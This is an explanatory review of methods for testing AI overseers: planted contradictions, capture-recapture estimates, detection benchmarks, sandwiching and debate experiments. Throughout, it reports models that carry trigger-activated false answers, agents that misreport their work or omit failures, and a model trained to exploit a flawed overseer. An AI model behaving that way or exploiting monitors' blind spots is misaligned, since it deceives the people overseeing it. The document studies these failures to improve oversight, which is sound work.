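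False alarms do further damage if the flags are used in training. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) describes a training method that gives wrongly flagged honest answers the same negative reward as flagged lies. At the rates in the first example, 100 of 109 penalties would go to honest transcripts.

### Estimating the faults that nobody planted

Software testers have also used planted faults to estimate how many real ones remain in a program. *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (Aurigemma and Panko, 2010) credits this method, called error seeding, to Mills (1972).

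Suppose a tester plants 50 contradictions in a collection of transcripts. The overseer catches 40 of them (80%) and also finds 12 genuine contradictions that nobody planted. If it also caught 80% of the unplanted ones, there were 12/0.8 = 15 of those, and it missed 3.

If an overseer catches 40 of 50 planted contradictions and finds 12 others, its recall on the planted ones is 80%. At the same recall on unplanted contradictions, there were 15 and it missed 3. But if its recall on those is 30%, there were 40 and it missed 28. The tester would see the same results in both cases, and a larger test wouldn't reveal the difference. The exact interval for 40 catches out of 50 is 66% to 90%, and applying that range to the unplanted contradictions only moves their estimated total between 13 and 18.

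Estimating recall from planted faults assumes that they are as hard to find as unplanted ones, and that assumption fails. *Fault-Based Testing* (2007), a textbook chapter, compares the mistake to estimating the number of trout in a lake by tagging and recatching chub, a different fish. The estimate is valid only if the two are equally easy to catch or if someone knows how to adjust for the difference. In the chapter's view, a prediction with known weaknesses is still better than a guess, but should not be relied on much. According to Aurigemma and Panko, people tend to plant faults that are simple to define, and in practice error seeding has given good estimates for faults that are easy to find but not for difficult ones. Recall on planted contradictions is likely to overstate an overseer's recall on unplanted ones, since a model trying to deceive has a reason to avoid obvious contradictions.

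A related method, capture-recapture, needs no planted faults. Biologists use it to count animals, and El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, examine its use in software inspection. Suppose overseer A finds 30 genuine faults and overseer B finds 24, with 18 on both lists. B found 18 of A's 30, so its recall is about 60%, and its 24 faults imply a total of 24/0.6 = 40. In general,

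N = (faults found by A × faults found by B) / faults found by both

The two lists together contain 36 different faults, so the estimate is that both overseers missed 4.

This works only if B is no more likely to find the faults A found than the ones A missed. Suppose there are another 60 lies that contradict nothing either overseer can read. Neither overseer finds any of them, so the three counts stay the same and the estimate is still 40, although the true total is 100. Milder differences in difficulty also make the estimate too low. If both overseers tend to find the easy faults, their lists overlap more than they would by chance, which makes N smaller.

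*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) provides data for checking the formula against a known total. Two AI reviewers, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, searched computer code, tutorials and presentation scripts that contained 150 planted errors. Claude found 56 and GPT-5.4 found 64, with 35 in common. The formula gives 56 × 64/35 ≈ 102 errors, of which both reviewers would have missed 17. They both missed 65. A program classified errors as found or missed, and nobody checked its results by hand, so some of the 65 may not be real misses. Even so, the estimate was almost a third too low, and shared blind spots would cause an underestimate.

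Using models from different companies may not help much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' mistakes coincide more when the models are accurate and when they share a developer. But *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that AI judges from different companies were about as correlated as judges from the same one. Song found a modest difference. Two Claude sessions both found 52% of the errors that either found, compared with 37% to 46% for Claude and another company's model.

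Capture-recapture estimates are more reliable with more overseers. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* found that with fewer than four inspectors, no version of the method was accurate enough, and the estimates were substantially too low. But adding overseers doesn't help with lies that leave no evidence for any of them to read, so the estimate is better treated as a minimum.

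### The visible share

Those lies also limit what recall on planted cases can show about deception. Let v be the visible share, r the overseer's recall on deceptive outputs that leave a readable inconsistency, and q the rate at which it flags the other deceptive outputs for some other reason. Its recall on natural deception is then

R = v·r + (1 − v)·q

If v = 0.4, r = 0.9 and q = 0.05, then R = 0.36 + 0.03 = 0.39, so an overseer that catches 90% of visible inconsistencies catches only 39% of deception. Planted contradictions measure only the 0.9, because testers make sure every one is visible. In the earlier example with 10 deceptive transcripts, the overseer would catch about 4 instead of 9, and its precision would fall from 8% to under 4%.

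More planted cases can make r more precise, but that has little effect on R. Raising r from 0.85 to 0.95 raises R only from 0.37 to 0.41, while raising v from 0.1 to 0.8 raises R from 0.14 to 0.73.

Low values of v are plausible, at least by analogy. In the student-built spreadsheets that Aurigemma and Panko studied, 81 of the 97 errors were planning mistakes, made before the student typed anything into the cell. Such mistakes may leave no trace that a checking program could find.

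The value of r also depends on the mix of faults. In Ghafouri's study, a majority of the judges caught 90% of orders that the agent reported but never placed, and 35% of misreported values. The test contained 60 of each, so combined recall was about 63%. If real agents misreported values four times as often as they invented orders, combined recall would be 46%. That estimate still assumes that real faults of each type are as easy to catch as the planted ones.

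If the overseer sees the same text from a lying model as it would from an honest one, q is the false-positive rate on that text. But q can be higher if the overseer knows enough about the subject to doubt the claim itself. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) tested models trained to answer falsely whenever a trigger appeared in the prompt. Their reasoning usually treated the false answer as correct, so it showed little sign of an attempt to mislead. In the main experiments, a monitor flagged between 11% and 25% of these answers, compared with 2% to 5% of correct answers to prompts without the trigger. The paper classes such answers as false but not deceptive, so they are only a rough guide to q.

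To estimate v, testers need deceptive outputs that they identified without looking for inconsistencies. Using only outputs that the overseer has already caught would greatly overstate v. In the illustration, the overseer catches 0.39 of all deceptive outputs, made up of 0.36 that are visible and 0.03 that are not, so its catches would suggest a visible share of 92% instead of 40%.

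## How well do AI models find planted contradictions?

In tests with known contradictions, AI models find anywhere from 2% to 99% of them. Some of this spread reflects progress, since many of the published scores are for models from 2024 and 2025. Scores also depend on the type of contradiction and on what the tester counts as finding it.

### Flags with the wrong evidence

In most early tests, a model had to judge whether two sentences conflicted. ContraDoc, which Jierui Li, Vipul Raheja and Dhruv Kumar published in 2023, uses whole documents. It has 449 documents with one contradictory sentence each and 442 with none, all labelled by people. The documents average about 37 sentences. The contradictions fall into eight types. For example, a document might state that all kidney donors are between 20 and 45 and then mention a donor aged 70. In other types, a sentence negates an earlier one,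 reverses someone's opinion or gives an effect that doesn't fit its cause.

*Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested two models from 2024 on these documents. The models had to say whether each document contradicted itself and quote the conflicting sentences. GPT-4o, when asked directly, flagged 76.3% of the faulty documents and 39.9% of the clean ones. It quoted the planted sentence in only 53.6% of the faulty documents. In another 22.7%, it correctly reported a contradiction but quoted the wrong sentences.

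Most of those flags were probably false alarms that happened to fall on faulty documents. GPT-4o failed to quote the planted sentence in 46.4% of the faulty documents. If it raised false alarms on these as often as on clean documents (39.9%), it would flag 0.464 × 0.399 = 18.5% of faulty documents for the wrong reason, which is close to the observed 22.7%.

When an overseer correctly flags a text as contradictory but cites the wrong sentences, it is only a weak success. A person who checks the cited sentences will find that they agree, and may dismiss the flag and leave the real contradiction in the text. If the flag is used as a penalty in training, the overseen model might have received the same penalty without the contradiction, so the penalty does little to discourage contradictions.

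Quoting the planted sentence isn't enough either, because a model could quote the entire document. Tan and colleagues therefore use two measures. If E is the set of planted sentences and Ê is the set that the model quotes, the model scores a hit when Ê contains all of E, and its evidence precision is

|E ∩ Ê| / |Ê|

On ContraDoc, this precision is hard to interpret. The instructions ask for sentences that contradict each other, but E contains only the planted sentence, so a model that correctly quotes both sentences scores 50% precision.

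The next table compares four ways of asking. "Majority vote" repeats the question and takes the most common answer. "Self-review" asks the model to reconsider its answer unless it is very confident. "Redact and retry" deletes the sentences the model quoted, asks again until the model finds nothing more, and then has it choose from everything it quoted.

| Model and method | Faulty documents flagged | Clean documents flagged | Planted sentence quoted |
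|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, direct question | 76.3% | 39.9% | 53.6% |
| GPT-4o, majority vote | 78.7% | 29.7% | 55.6% |
| GPT-4o, self-review | 67.0% | 14.4% | 49.0% |
| GPT-4o, redact and retry | 76.3% | 39.9% | 57.1% |
| Llama 3.2 90B, direct question | 61.6% | 25.4% | 41.2% |
| Llama 3.2 90B, self-review | 26.7% | 11.9% | 19.6% |

Instructing GPT-4o to review its own work improved its performance, widening the gap between its recall and its false-positive rate from 36 to 53 percentage points. The same instruction made Llama withdraw more than half of its correct flags, and its gap shrank from 36 points to 15. Because an instruction's effect can differ this much between models, testers have to repeat the measurement whenever they change the model.

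Tan and colleagues also joined pairs of faulty documents to make 224 longer ones with two planted sentences each. With majority voting, GPT-4o flagged 87.8% of these but quoted both planted sentences in only 4.6%. The 87.8% may be inflated, because the joined documents are about twice as long as the clean ones and so give a model more chances to report contradictions that aren't there. The 4.6% is more informative, since someone who corrected only what GPT-4o quoted would nearly always leave a contradiction behind.

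### Contradictory directions on a map

Some contradictions can be found only by calculation. *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (Lin, Tao and colleagues, 2025) described a fictional map with a chain of directions, each giving one object's position relative to another (for example, 5 units east and 2 units north). For n objects, n − 1 directions are enough to fix every position. The test gave n directions that could not all be true, then asked where one object lay relative to another. The model could answer that the directions were inconsistent.

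Among the large models, GPT-4o did so in 15% of 380 questions, DeepSeek-V3 in 38%, DeepSeek-R1 in 58%, o1-mini in 91%, and o4-mini, which OpenAI released in April 2025, in 98.95%. R1, o1-mini and o4-mini are reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer.

The result suggests that step-by-step reasoning helps when a contradiction has to be calculated. Even when the chain of directions was consistent, GPT-4o got the east–west relation wrong for 73% of pairs, while o4-mini made no such errors. GPT-4o also made none when given every object's coordinates, so it could compare positions but couldn't work them out from a chain of directions.

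The 99% is much weaker evidence of how well o4-mini would do as an overseer. Lin and colleagues report no false-positive rate for this test. The instructions also told the models what to say if the directions conflicted, which encourages them to check. The 380 questions may all be about a single map, since 20 objects form exactly 380 ordered pairs. If so, the test would be closer to one planted case than to 380.

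### Errors planted in scientific papers

Scientific papers are more like the material an overseer would read, because a claim on the first page may depend on a table ten pages later. Dycke and Gurevych (2025), in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, planted errors in 133 papers that AI conferences had accepted. GPT-4o-mini listed each paper's findings, the conclusions behind them and the results behind those conclusions. It then broke one of these links and edited the paper to match:

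- A changed finding claims more than the paper supports. It may turn a correlation into a cause, swap cause and effect, or drop a condition.
- A changed conclusion includes a result that no experiment produced.
- A changed result no longer supports the conclusion drawn from it. In one paper, a score of 0.907 in a table became 0.807.

This produced 391 faulty versions. Another 540 versions had harmless changes to spelling, grammar or layout. Three researchers in the field checked 92 of the faulty versions and judged that 90% of the edits damaged the paper's soundness. However, they often disagreed about this (agreement was 0.20, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), so some of the planted errors are debatable.

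Twelve automatic reviewers, built on models such as GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3, then reviewed the papers. Dycke and Gurevych measured whether the reviews became more critical, with more comments on soundness, fewer positive statements and lower scores. They didn't look for mentions of the error, because a reviewer may notice an error and decide that other problems matter more. None of the twelve reacted significantly more to the planted errors than to the harmless edits on any of these measures.

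To confirm that the method could detect a reaction, the researchers created an artificial reviewer that always mentioned the planted error and lowered its score. This reviewer differed significantly on all three measures. The strongest reaction from a real reviewer was about 7% as large as the artificial reviewer's.

The reviewers may still have found some of the planted errors, since an occasional mention could easily be lost in the variation between reviews. Depending on the system, the review of a harmless version shared only 27% to 57% of its statements with the review of the original.

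Fang, Feng and Gurevych measured recall directly in *ProReviewer* (June 2026). They used 115 of the same papers, each with one version per type of error, and counted a planted error as found when a weakness listed in the review identified it. The table gives the share found, with model sizes in billions of parameters (B).

| Reviewing system | Model | Changed finding | Changed result | Changed conclusion | All |
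|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProReviewer | Qwen3, 8B | 24% | 29% | 27% | 27% |
| AI-Scientist-v2 | Qwen3.5, 397B | 9% | 26% | 27% | 21% |
| TreeReview | Qwen3.5, 397B | 10% | 20% | 26% | 19% |
| ReviewRL | Qwen3, 8B | 12% | 16% | 22% | 17% |
| AgentReview | Qwen3.5, 397B | 10% | 16% | 20% | 15% |
| DeepReview | Qwen3, 8B | 3% | 2% | 9% | 5% |
| CycleReviewer | Qwen3, 8B | 1% | 1% | 4% | 2% |

ProReviewer reads a paper one section at a time and keeps a log of the paper's claims. As it finds evidence, it marks each claim as supported, weak or invalid, and it can go back to earlier sections. Its review has to cite entries in the log. With this procedure and special training, a small model found more errors than systems built on a model about 50 times larger.

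An AI judge decided whether each review had identified the planted error. People checked 50 of its decisions and confirmed 88% of the successes it had counted, so the scores may be slightly too high. The test scored only the faulty versions, so a reviewer that complained about overstated claims in every paper would get credit for some of the planted errors. The judge was supposed to reject such general complaints.

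Fang and colleagues then examined 150 errors that ProReviewer had missed, 50 of each type. In 44% of the missed conclusion errors, the inconsistency was in the log but not in the review. In one example, ProReviewer's log marked a claim as weak because it overstated the results, but the review mentioned only missing comparisons and too few follow-up experiments. If the reviews had included every inconsistency that was in the logs, ProReviewer's recall on conclusion errors would have been about 59% instead of 27% (0.27 + 0.73 × 0.44).

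Ghafouri's judges sometimes did the same. Operators could ask the overseer to list every conflict it notices, rather than give an overall assessment, and use a separate step to decide which ones matter. This would probably also produce more false alarms.

### Contradictions and errors that nobody planted

Two other collections contain naturally occurring faults that people labelled afterwards. The first, WikiCollide, comes from Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*. They built CLAIRE, an AI agent that searches Wikipedia for passages that contradict a given statement from it and scores how likely a contradiction is. With CLAIRE's help, annotators labelled 955 statements from a November 2024 copy of Wikipedia and found that 331 contradicted something elsewhere in it.

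The best automatic system was CLAIRE running on GPT-4o, with an AUROC of 75.1%. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen inconsistent statement gets a higher score than a randomly chosen consistent one, so guessing would give 50%. CLAIRE classified 69.3% of the test statements correctly, but labeling every statement consistent would have been correct for 59% of them.

The way the statements were chosen and labelled biases these figures in both directions. An automatic filter discarded statements when it found no passage that seemed to contradict them, so the consistent statements that remained were unusually likely to cause false alarms. But annotators relied on CLAIRE's searches, and may have labelled a statement consistent because CLAIRE had failed to find the passage that contradicted it.

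In a random sample of 700 statements, which gives a better idea of ordinary use, CLAIRE flagged 44 and people confirmed 23 of them, a precision of 52%. Semnani and colleagues conclude that at least 3.3% of the facts in English Wikipedia contradict another fact there. In a small trial, eight experienced editors found 64.7% more inconsistencies with CLAIRE than with their usual tools in the same amount of time. An overseer that raises many false alarms can therefore still be useful if people check its flags.

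The second collection, DeltaBench, contains 1,236 long pieces of reasoning that AI models wrote while solving problems in mathematics, programming, science and logic. In *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) had graduates in relevant subjects mark which sections contained errors. Many of these errors are not contradictions, but an overseer would have to read this kind of reasoning.

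GPT-4-turbo did best. It found 57% of the faulty sections, but only 37% of the sections it flagged were faulty. Its F1 score, which combines recall and precision and is high only if both are, was 40.8%. The reasoning models did worse. The table shows their scores alongside those from the map test.

| Model | Contradictory directions noticed | F1 on DeltaBench |
|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 91% | 20% |
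| DeepSeek-R1 | 58% | 28% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38% | 27% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 31% |

GPT-4o came last on the map and first of these four on DeltaBench, while o1-mini did the opposite. A model does its own calculation on the map, but on DeltaBench it has to judge someone else's, spread over an average of 16 sections. Success at finding one kind of contradiction is therefore poor evidence of success at finding another, so tests of an overseer should use the kind of material the overseer will read.

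DeltaBench also gives a reason not to let a model oversee itself. DeepSeek-R1 had an F1 of 33% on other models' reasoning but only 21% on its own.

All the models tested on DeltaBench are from early 2025 or earlier, and newer ones can do much better. Yang and colleagues' 2026 checker, built on GPT-6 Astra, caught most of the unfaithful claims in coding agents' reports, although it was given a list of common types of misreporting and a log to check each claim against. But in Song's 2026 test, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each missed more than half of the planted errors.

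### What makes a contradiction hard to find

The distance between the two conflicting statements is probably one factor. Psychologists have found that people often miss contradictions in unfamiliar texts, especially when the statements are far apart. Semnani and colleagues noticed that people are generally good at judging whether two passages conflict but struggle to find the passages. For example, one Wikipedia article says that François de Bourbon-Montpensier became Duke of Châtellerault in 1515, but a table on another page dates the title to 1492, the year he was born. Anyone who saw both would spot the problem, but someone reading only one page has no reason to look for the other.

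It is harder to say how much the distance between two contradictory statements matters for AI models, because none of these tests varies distance alone. Testers could measure its effect by placing the same two statements two sentences apart in one copy of a document and twenty pages apart in another.

Numbers are involved in 54.7% of the real contradictions collected in WikiCollide, and 23% of all contradictions in the dataset are differences of a single unit, often in a date. ProReviewer never checked the altered value against the relevant table or figure in about half of the changed results it missed. Numbers are easier to check when the working is shown. For most models, calculation errors were the easiest to detect of the five most common error types on DeltaBench. DeepSeek-V3, for instance, had an F1 of 36% on calculation errors and 23% on strategy errors.

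Numbers also cause false alarms, because two figures may differ only by rounding. CLAIRE made this mistake. It also confused people who share a name, treated two translations of an album title as a conflict, and compared statements about different periods.

Contradictions are also harder to find when a reviewer has to infer them. Of the 50 changed findings in the sample that ProReviewer missed, 12 had cause and effect reversed. Its reviews touched on only three of these, and vaguely. "A causes B" and "B causes A" may sound equally plausible, and a reviewer can only tell from the design of the experiment which one the evidence supports.

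Omissions are difficult for a different reason. There may be no false sentence to find, since a claim can still read well after its condition is dropped. Dropping a condition was one of the ways Dycke and Gurevych changed findings, and changed findings were the type of error that most systems in the June 2026 comparison found least often. An overseer can catch an omission if it knows what should be there. Ghafouri's judges, for example, usually noticed when an agent had skipped a required laboratory check.

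A report can be dishonest without breaking any such requirement. If an agent's log records 45 passing tests and 3 failures, and the agent reports only that 45 tests passed, the report is misleading but agrees with the log.

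## Can sandwiching test an overseer on problems its users cannot check?

A planted contradiction tests an overseer on a fault that the tester understands. But operators most need an overseer for material they don't understand, where they can't tell whether its flags are correct. In 2021 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, proposed a way to test oversight in that situation. Cotra called it sandwiching because it places a model between people who know less about a task than the model does and people who know more.

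### The three layers

The bottom layer is people who understand what the task is but can't reliably do it or judge whether someone else has. The middle layer is a model that has much of the knowledge they lack but doesn't reliably use it to help them. The top layer is a group of experts. The people at the bottom can use any other method to try to get expert-quality work out of the model, but they can't consult the experts or read anything the experts have written. The experts only score the result. In one of Cotra's examples, people who can't program try to train a model to write short programs as well as it would if software engineers had trained it.

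The test is informative because it bans expert help. This imitates a future in which no expert can check the model, where a method that needs even a few expert labels would fail. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes the research as two loops. In the inner loop, the non-experts adjust their method until they are convinced it works. The experts then check whether they were right, and in the outer loop the researchers revise the method and start again. The goal is a method that works on the first attempt, before any expert has seen the results.

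The users of an overseer that flags inconsistencies are the bottom layer of the sandwich. Suppose hospital managers receive AI-written summaries of patients' records. In one summary, a patient received heparin until the morning of an operation but, a page later, had no anticoagulants that week. Heparin is an anticoagulant, so the two statements conflict, but a manager without medical training probably wouldn't notice. The overseer flags the pair and explains the conflict, and the manager decides whether to accept the flag.

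Doctors who had no part in building the overseer then review the same summaries. They should search for contradictions themselves before they see any flags, or they may look only where the overseer looked. Afterwards, they decide which flags are real. Their findings give the overseer's recall and false-positive rate for contradictions that nobody planted, and show how often the managers dismissed good flags or accepted bad ones. The doctors will still overlook some contradictions, so the recall is relative to what experts can find.

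### How much of the gap the overseer closes

Testers can express the result as the share of the gap between users and experts that the overseer closes:

G = (A − U) / (E − U)

Here U is the users' accuracy without help, A is their accuracy with the overseer, and E is the experts' accuracy. Suppose the managers can tell a consistent summary from an inconsistent one 50% of the time without help (no better than guessing) and 65% of the time with the overseer, while the doctors can do so 90% of the time. The overseer has closed 15 points of the 40-point gap between managers and doctors, so G is 37.5%. G would be 0% if the overseer made no difference, 100% if the managers became as accurate as the doctors, and negative if the overseer made the managers less accurate.

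Dividing by the gap allows comparisons between easy and hard tasks but also magnifies sampling error. If the managers judged 100 summaries with the overseer and another 100 without it, the 95% interval for the 15-point improvement would run from about 1.5 to 28.5 points. G could then be anywhere from 4% to 71%, even if the doctors' accuracy were known exactly.

### The first experiment

Bowman and colleagues ran the first test of sandwiching, using the simplest method they could think of. People chatted with a model and then answered a multiple-choice question. Some questions came from MMLU, a collection of exam questions up to professional level. Others came from QuALITY, which asks about short stories of around 5,000 words. Participants had five minutes per QuALITY question, too little time to read the story, but the model had the full text. The model was an Anthropic chat assistant with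 52 billion parameters, far weaker than current models.

Five people worked on each set, answering 100 questions with the model and a different 100 without it. The researchers excluded one person from each group who scored too high without the model (84% on MMLU and 89% on QuALITY), because sandwiching needs participants who do worse than the model. They used existing estimates of expert accuracy instead of recruiting experts.

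| | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Person with model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts | 90.0% | 93.5% |
| Gap closed (G) | 55% | 63% |

Some participants worked much like an overseer that looks for inconsistencies. They asked the model about each answer option as a separate true-or-false question, resetting the conversation in between, and looked for conflicting replies. They found this useful, but the experiment didn't measure how much it helped.

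The experiment was easier in one respect than full sandwiching, because participants saw the correct answer after each question and could learn which tactics worked, although their accuracy hardly changed between the first half and the second. Their overconfidence was a more serious problem. When their combined answer to an MMLU question had the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right only 81% of the time, and without an answer key nobody could have told which of those answers were wrong.

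### Overseeing a model or deferring to it

In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the conversations and suggested a less encouraging explanation for part of this success. The participants may simply have answered the MMLU questions they knew and accepted the model's answer to the rest. They did best on questions where they never consulted the model. They sent it an average of 4.5 messages before a correct answer and 5.6 before a wrong one, and they were less often right when they had reset the conversation. These results give little sign that questioning the model exposed its mistakes, though they don't prove that questioning it did harm, because people would naturally ask more about hard questions.

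A rough calculation shows how much that strategy could raise scores. Someone who knows the answers to 43% of four-option questions and guesses the rest will score about 57%, which is what participants scored alone. If this person instead accepts the model's answer whenever they would have guessed, and the model is right 57% of the time, as it was when asked directly, their score rises to 0.43 + 0.57 × 0.57 ≈ 75%. Participants using the model scored 75.4%. The match is partly luck, since a model probably does worse than its average on questions that people find hard. Still, people could close half of the gap this way without catching any error they couldn't have caught alone. On harder tasks, they would know fewer of the answers and catch fewer errors.

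The explanation doesn't fit QuALITY, where participants knew almost nothing about the stories beforehand and Recchia and colleagues found no similar pattern. Participants asked the model for a quotation that supported its answer, or searched the story for a term it had mentioned. QuALITY is therefore the better evidence for an overseer that detects inconsistencies, because such an overseer also directs its users to passages they can check.

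Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments of their own. In the smaller one, 192 people answered difficult two-option questions with help from GPT-3.5. They scored 69%, while the model alone scored 75%. People who also saw the model's arguments for both options scored 73%.

In the main experiment, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. They gave a first estimate, read an answer from GPT-4, and spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Half of them also received a list of points to research, which GPT-4 had written to help them evaluate its answer. GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time. The participants with the list scored 73% and those without it 74%, so neither group did better than it would have by accepting every answer.

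Their research even made participants more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers, though the increase was smaller than for its right ones. Many treated a failure to find contrary evidence as confirmation. GPT-4's advice may have contributed, since specialists thought that only 39% of its suggestions on the questions it got wrong were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. A hospital manager could make the same mistake with an overseer by briefly checking an unflagged summary, finding nothing wrong, and becoming more certain that it is sound.

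These results show why G needs a second baseline. Participants leaned only slightly towards the correct option before reading GPT-4's answers. If their accuracy at that point was 50% and experts would have scored 100%, participants without the list closed 48% of the gap, but accepting every answer would have closed 50%. When the model's own accuracy is higher than the users', testers should therefore also measure improvement from the model's accuracy. Measured this way, Bowman and colleagues' participants closed 40% of the remaining gap on MMLU and 37% on QuALITY. Likewise, users who review an overseer's flags should do better than users who accept all of them.

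Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, have a more basic objection to accuracy as a measure. If a judge believes everything a model says and the model is usually truthful, the judge will be accurate even though there is no oversight at all. They propose running each question twice, with a model arguing for the true answer in one run and the false answer in the other. The agent score difference is

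ASD = log p(true) − log p(false)

where p(true) is the probability that the judge gives the true answer after the model has argued for it, and p(false) is the probability that the judge gives the false answer after the model has argued for that. If these are 0.8 and 0.6, the difference is about 0.29. A judge who believes everything gives a probability of 1 both times, so the difference is 0. Paired discrimination works in a similar way, because it also subtracts the flags that an overseer would have raised anyway.

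Sudhir and colleagues tried this on 100 school mathematics problems, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. On a version of the score based on squared errors, debates between two models scored between 1.37 and 1.42, compared with 1.24 for a judge given no arguments. Letting the judge question a single model lowered the score to between 0.28 and 0.37, which was worse than giving it no arguments. But the models had been instructed to lie, and a model that deceives without being told to might argue differently.

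### Weak models in place of non-experts

Sandwiching experiments with people are slow and expensive. A cheaper version puts a weak AI model in the bottom layer, a stronger one in the middle, and expert-checked answers at the top. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) provides five datasets for this, covering medical exam questions, graduate-level science, mathematics, programming, and a mix of law, surgery and Lojban. Each contains long worked solutions, some correct and some flawed. For most of the flawed ones, experts have marked where the reasoning fails or described what is wrong.

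The datasets test whether a model can tell that a solution is flawed and whether it can identify the error. Some models that were about equally good at recognising flawed solutions differed widely at identifying the errors. In graduate-level science, for instance, GPT-4o recognised flawed solutions about as well as Claude Opus 4 and o3-mini, but identified fewer of the errors. A user who has to check a flag needs to know what the error is, so testers should choose the layers by the score for identifying errors.

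A model can serve as the non-expert in one subject and not in another. For example, o3-mini was good at finding errors in science but did very poorly on contract law, so it could serve as the non-expert there. On several datasets, Llama 3.3 70B was the weakest model, another model did clearly better, and the experts or the best model did better still, which gives the three levels of ability that sandwiching needs. The models in this comparison date from 2025 or earlier, and testers have to choose again as models improve.

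A weak model is still an imperfect substitute for a person. It may miss the same errors as the stronger model, and it doesn't get tired or run out of time as people do. Experts or models also wrote some of the flaws on request, and a deceptive model might make different ones.

### When a second model's objections help

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tests when criticism helps a weak judge, using an all-AI arrangement of this kind. A strong model answered a programming problem or logic puzzle and defended its answer. A second copy of the strong model, the critic, agreed or objected, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. Automated tests and hidden solutions showed whether it actually was. The critic's job resembles an overseer's, and the judge is in the position of the overseer's user.

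The table compares these debates with a version that had no critic. The gain is measured in macro-F1, the average of the judge's F1 scores on correct and incorrect answers. The last two columns show how often the judge had checked the answer for itself when it reached the right verdict.

| Strong model and judge | Task | Gain from critic (points) | Judge checked, no critic | Judge checked, with critic |
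|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5 122B, Qwen3.5 35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss 120B, gpt-oss 20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5 35B, Qwen3 4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

In the three pairings that improved, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. Most of the gain came from judges accepting fewer wrong answers. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less when it had a critic. Five pairings are too few to show which condition matters more, or whether both just reflect more capable models. The gain also depends on the judge's prompt. A simpler prompt cut the gain for the larger Qwen pair from 14.0 points to 7.3.

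*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal) describes two cases in which a critic correctly objected to a program, but the judge accepted only the first objection. In the first case, the program was supposed to build a tree whose branch sizes add up to a given number, but it accepted impossible totals. Without a critic, the judge tried the sample inputs and approved the program. The critic pointed out that a tree with three nodes can't have a total below 5, and the judge confirmed this and changed its verdict. In the second case, the critic objected that a program failed when its input was zero. The judge (gpt-oss 20B) produced a table of checks in which the program handled zero as a special case, though the program didn't do this, and dismissed the objection with high confidence.

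An overseer could fail in the same way even if its flags are accurate. Testers should therefore compare the overseer's accuracy with that of its users working alone, then read some transcripts to see whether users check the flags or only summarise them.

Further argument between the models added almost nothing. In the pairings that improved, the judge reached the same verdict 94–99% of the time whether it read the whole debate or just the opening statements. Further argument may matter more when the models are being trained. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) found that letting the first model answer the critic's objections gave no advantage with an ordinary judge, but helped a weakened judge stay accurate for longer during training. An overseer whose users know very little may therefore need to do more than flag a problem and explain it once.

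### Training the overseen model to find the overseer's weaknesses

A method can also pass a sandwiching test because the model being overseen never tries to exploit the method's weaknesses. Another experiment addressed this problem by rewarding the model for fooling its overseer, while a better overseer measured the model's actual performance.

The researchers used a simplified version of the word game Codenames. The model, Llama 2 7B, is given six good words and four bad ones and produces a clue. A guessing program picks words in order of their similarity to the clue and stops at the first bad one. The true score is the number of good words picked. The overseer, also a program, estimates that score. One flawed version ignores two of the bad words, and another underestimates how similar two of the bad words are to the clue. Some training runs added a bonus for clues that the flawed overseer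 rated higher than the better one did.

In some runs, the overseer had help from a second model. The first model listed the words its clue was meant to suggest, and the second named bad words that the program would supposedly pick before one of the listed words. The overseer then only had to check those objections.

| Overseer's flaw | Help from objections | True score, ordinary training | True score, rewarded for fooling the overseer |
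|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 3.29 | 3.29 |
| Ignores two bad words | No | 2.78 | 1.73 |
| Underestimates two bad words | No | 2.69 | 1.46 |
| Ignores two bad words | Yes | 2.95 | 2.87 |
| Underestimates two bad words | Yes | 2.60 | 2.40 |

The overseer that ignored two bad words gave an average score of 4.22 after ordinary training and 4.00 after adversarial training, although the true score had fallen by more than a third. Anyone relying on its scores would hardly have noticed the drop. Objections fixed this flaw because the overseer no longer had to look through the bad words itself.

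Objections could not correct the overseer that misjudged similarity, because it misjudged the objections too. The drop from 2.60 to 2.40 was small only because the trained model was poor at exploiting this flaw. When the researchers replaced the model with a program that searched through random clues, the true score fell from 2.25 to 1.16. The same search had no effect on the overseer that ignored bad words, as long as that overseer had objections to check. A test like this can miss a weakness if the attacker is too weak to find it.

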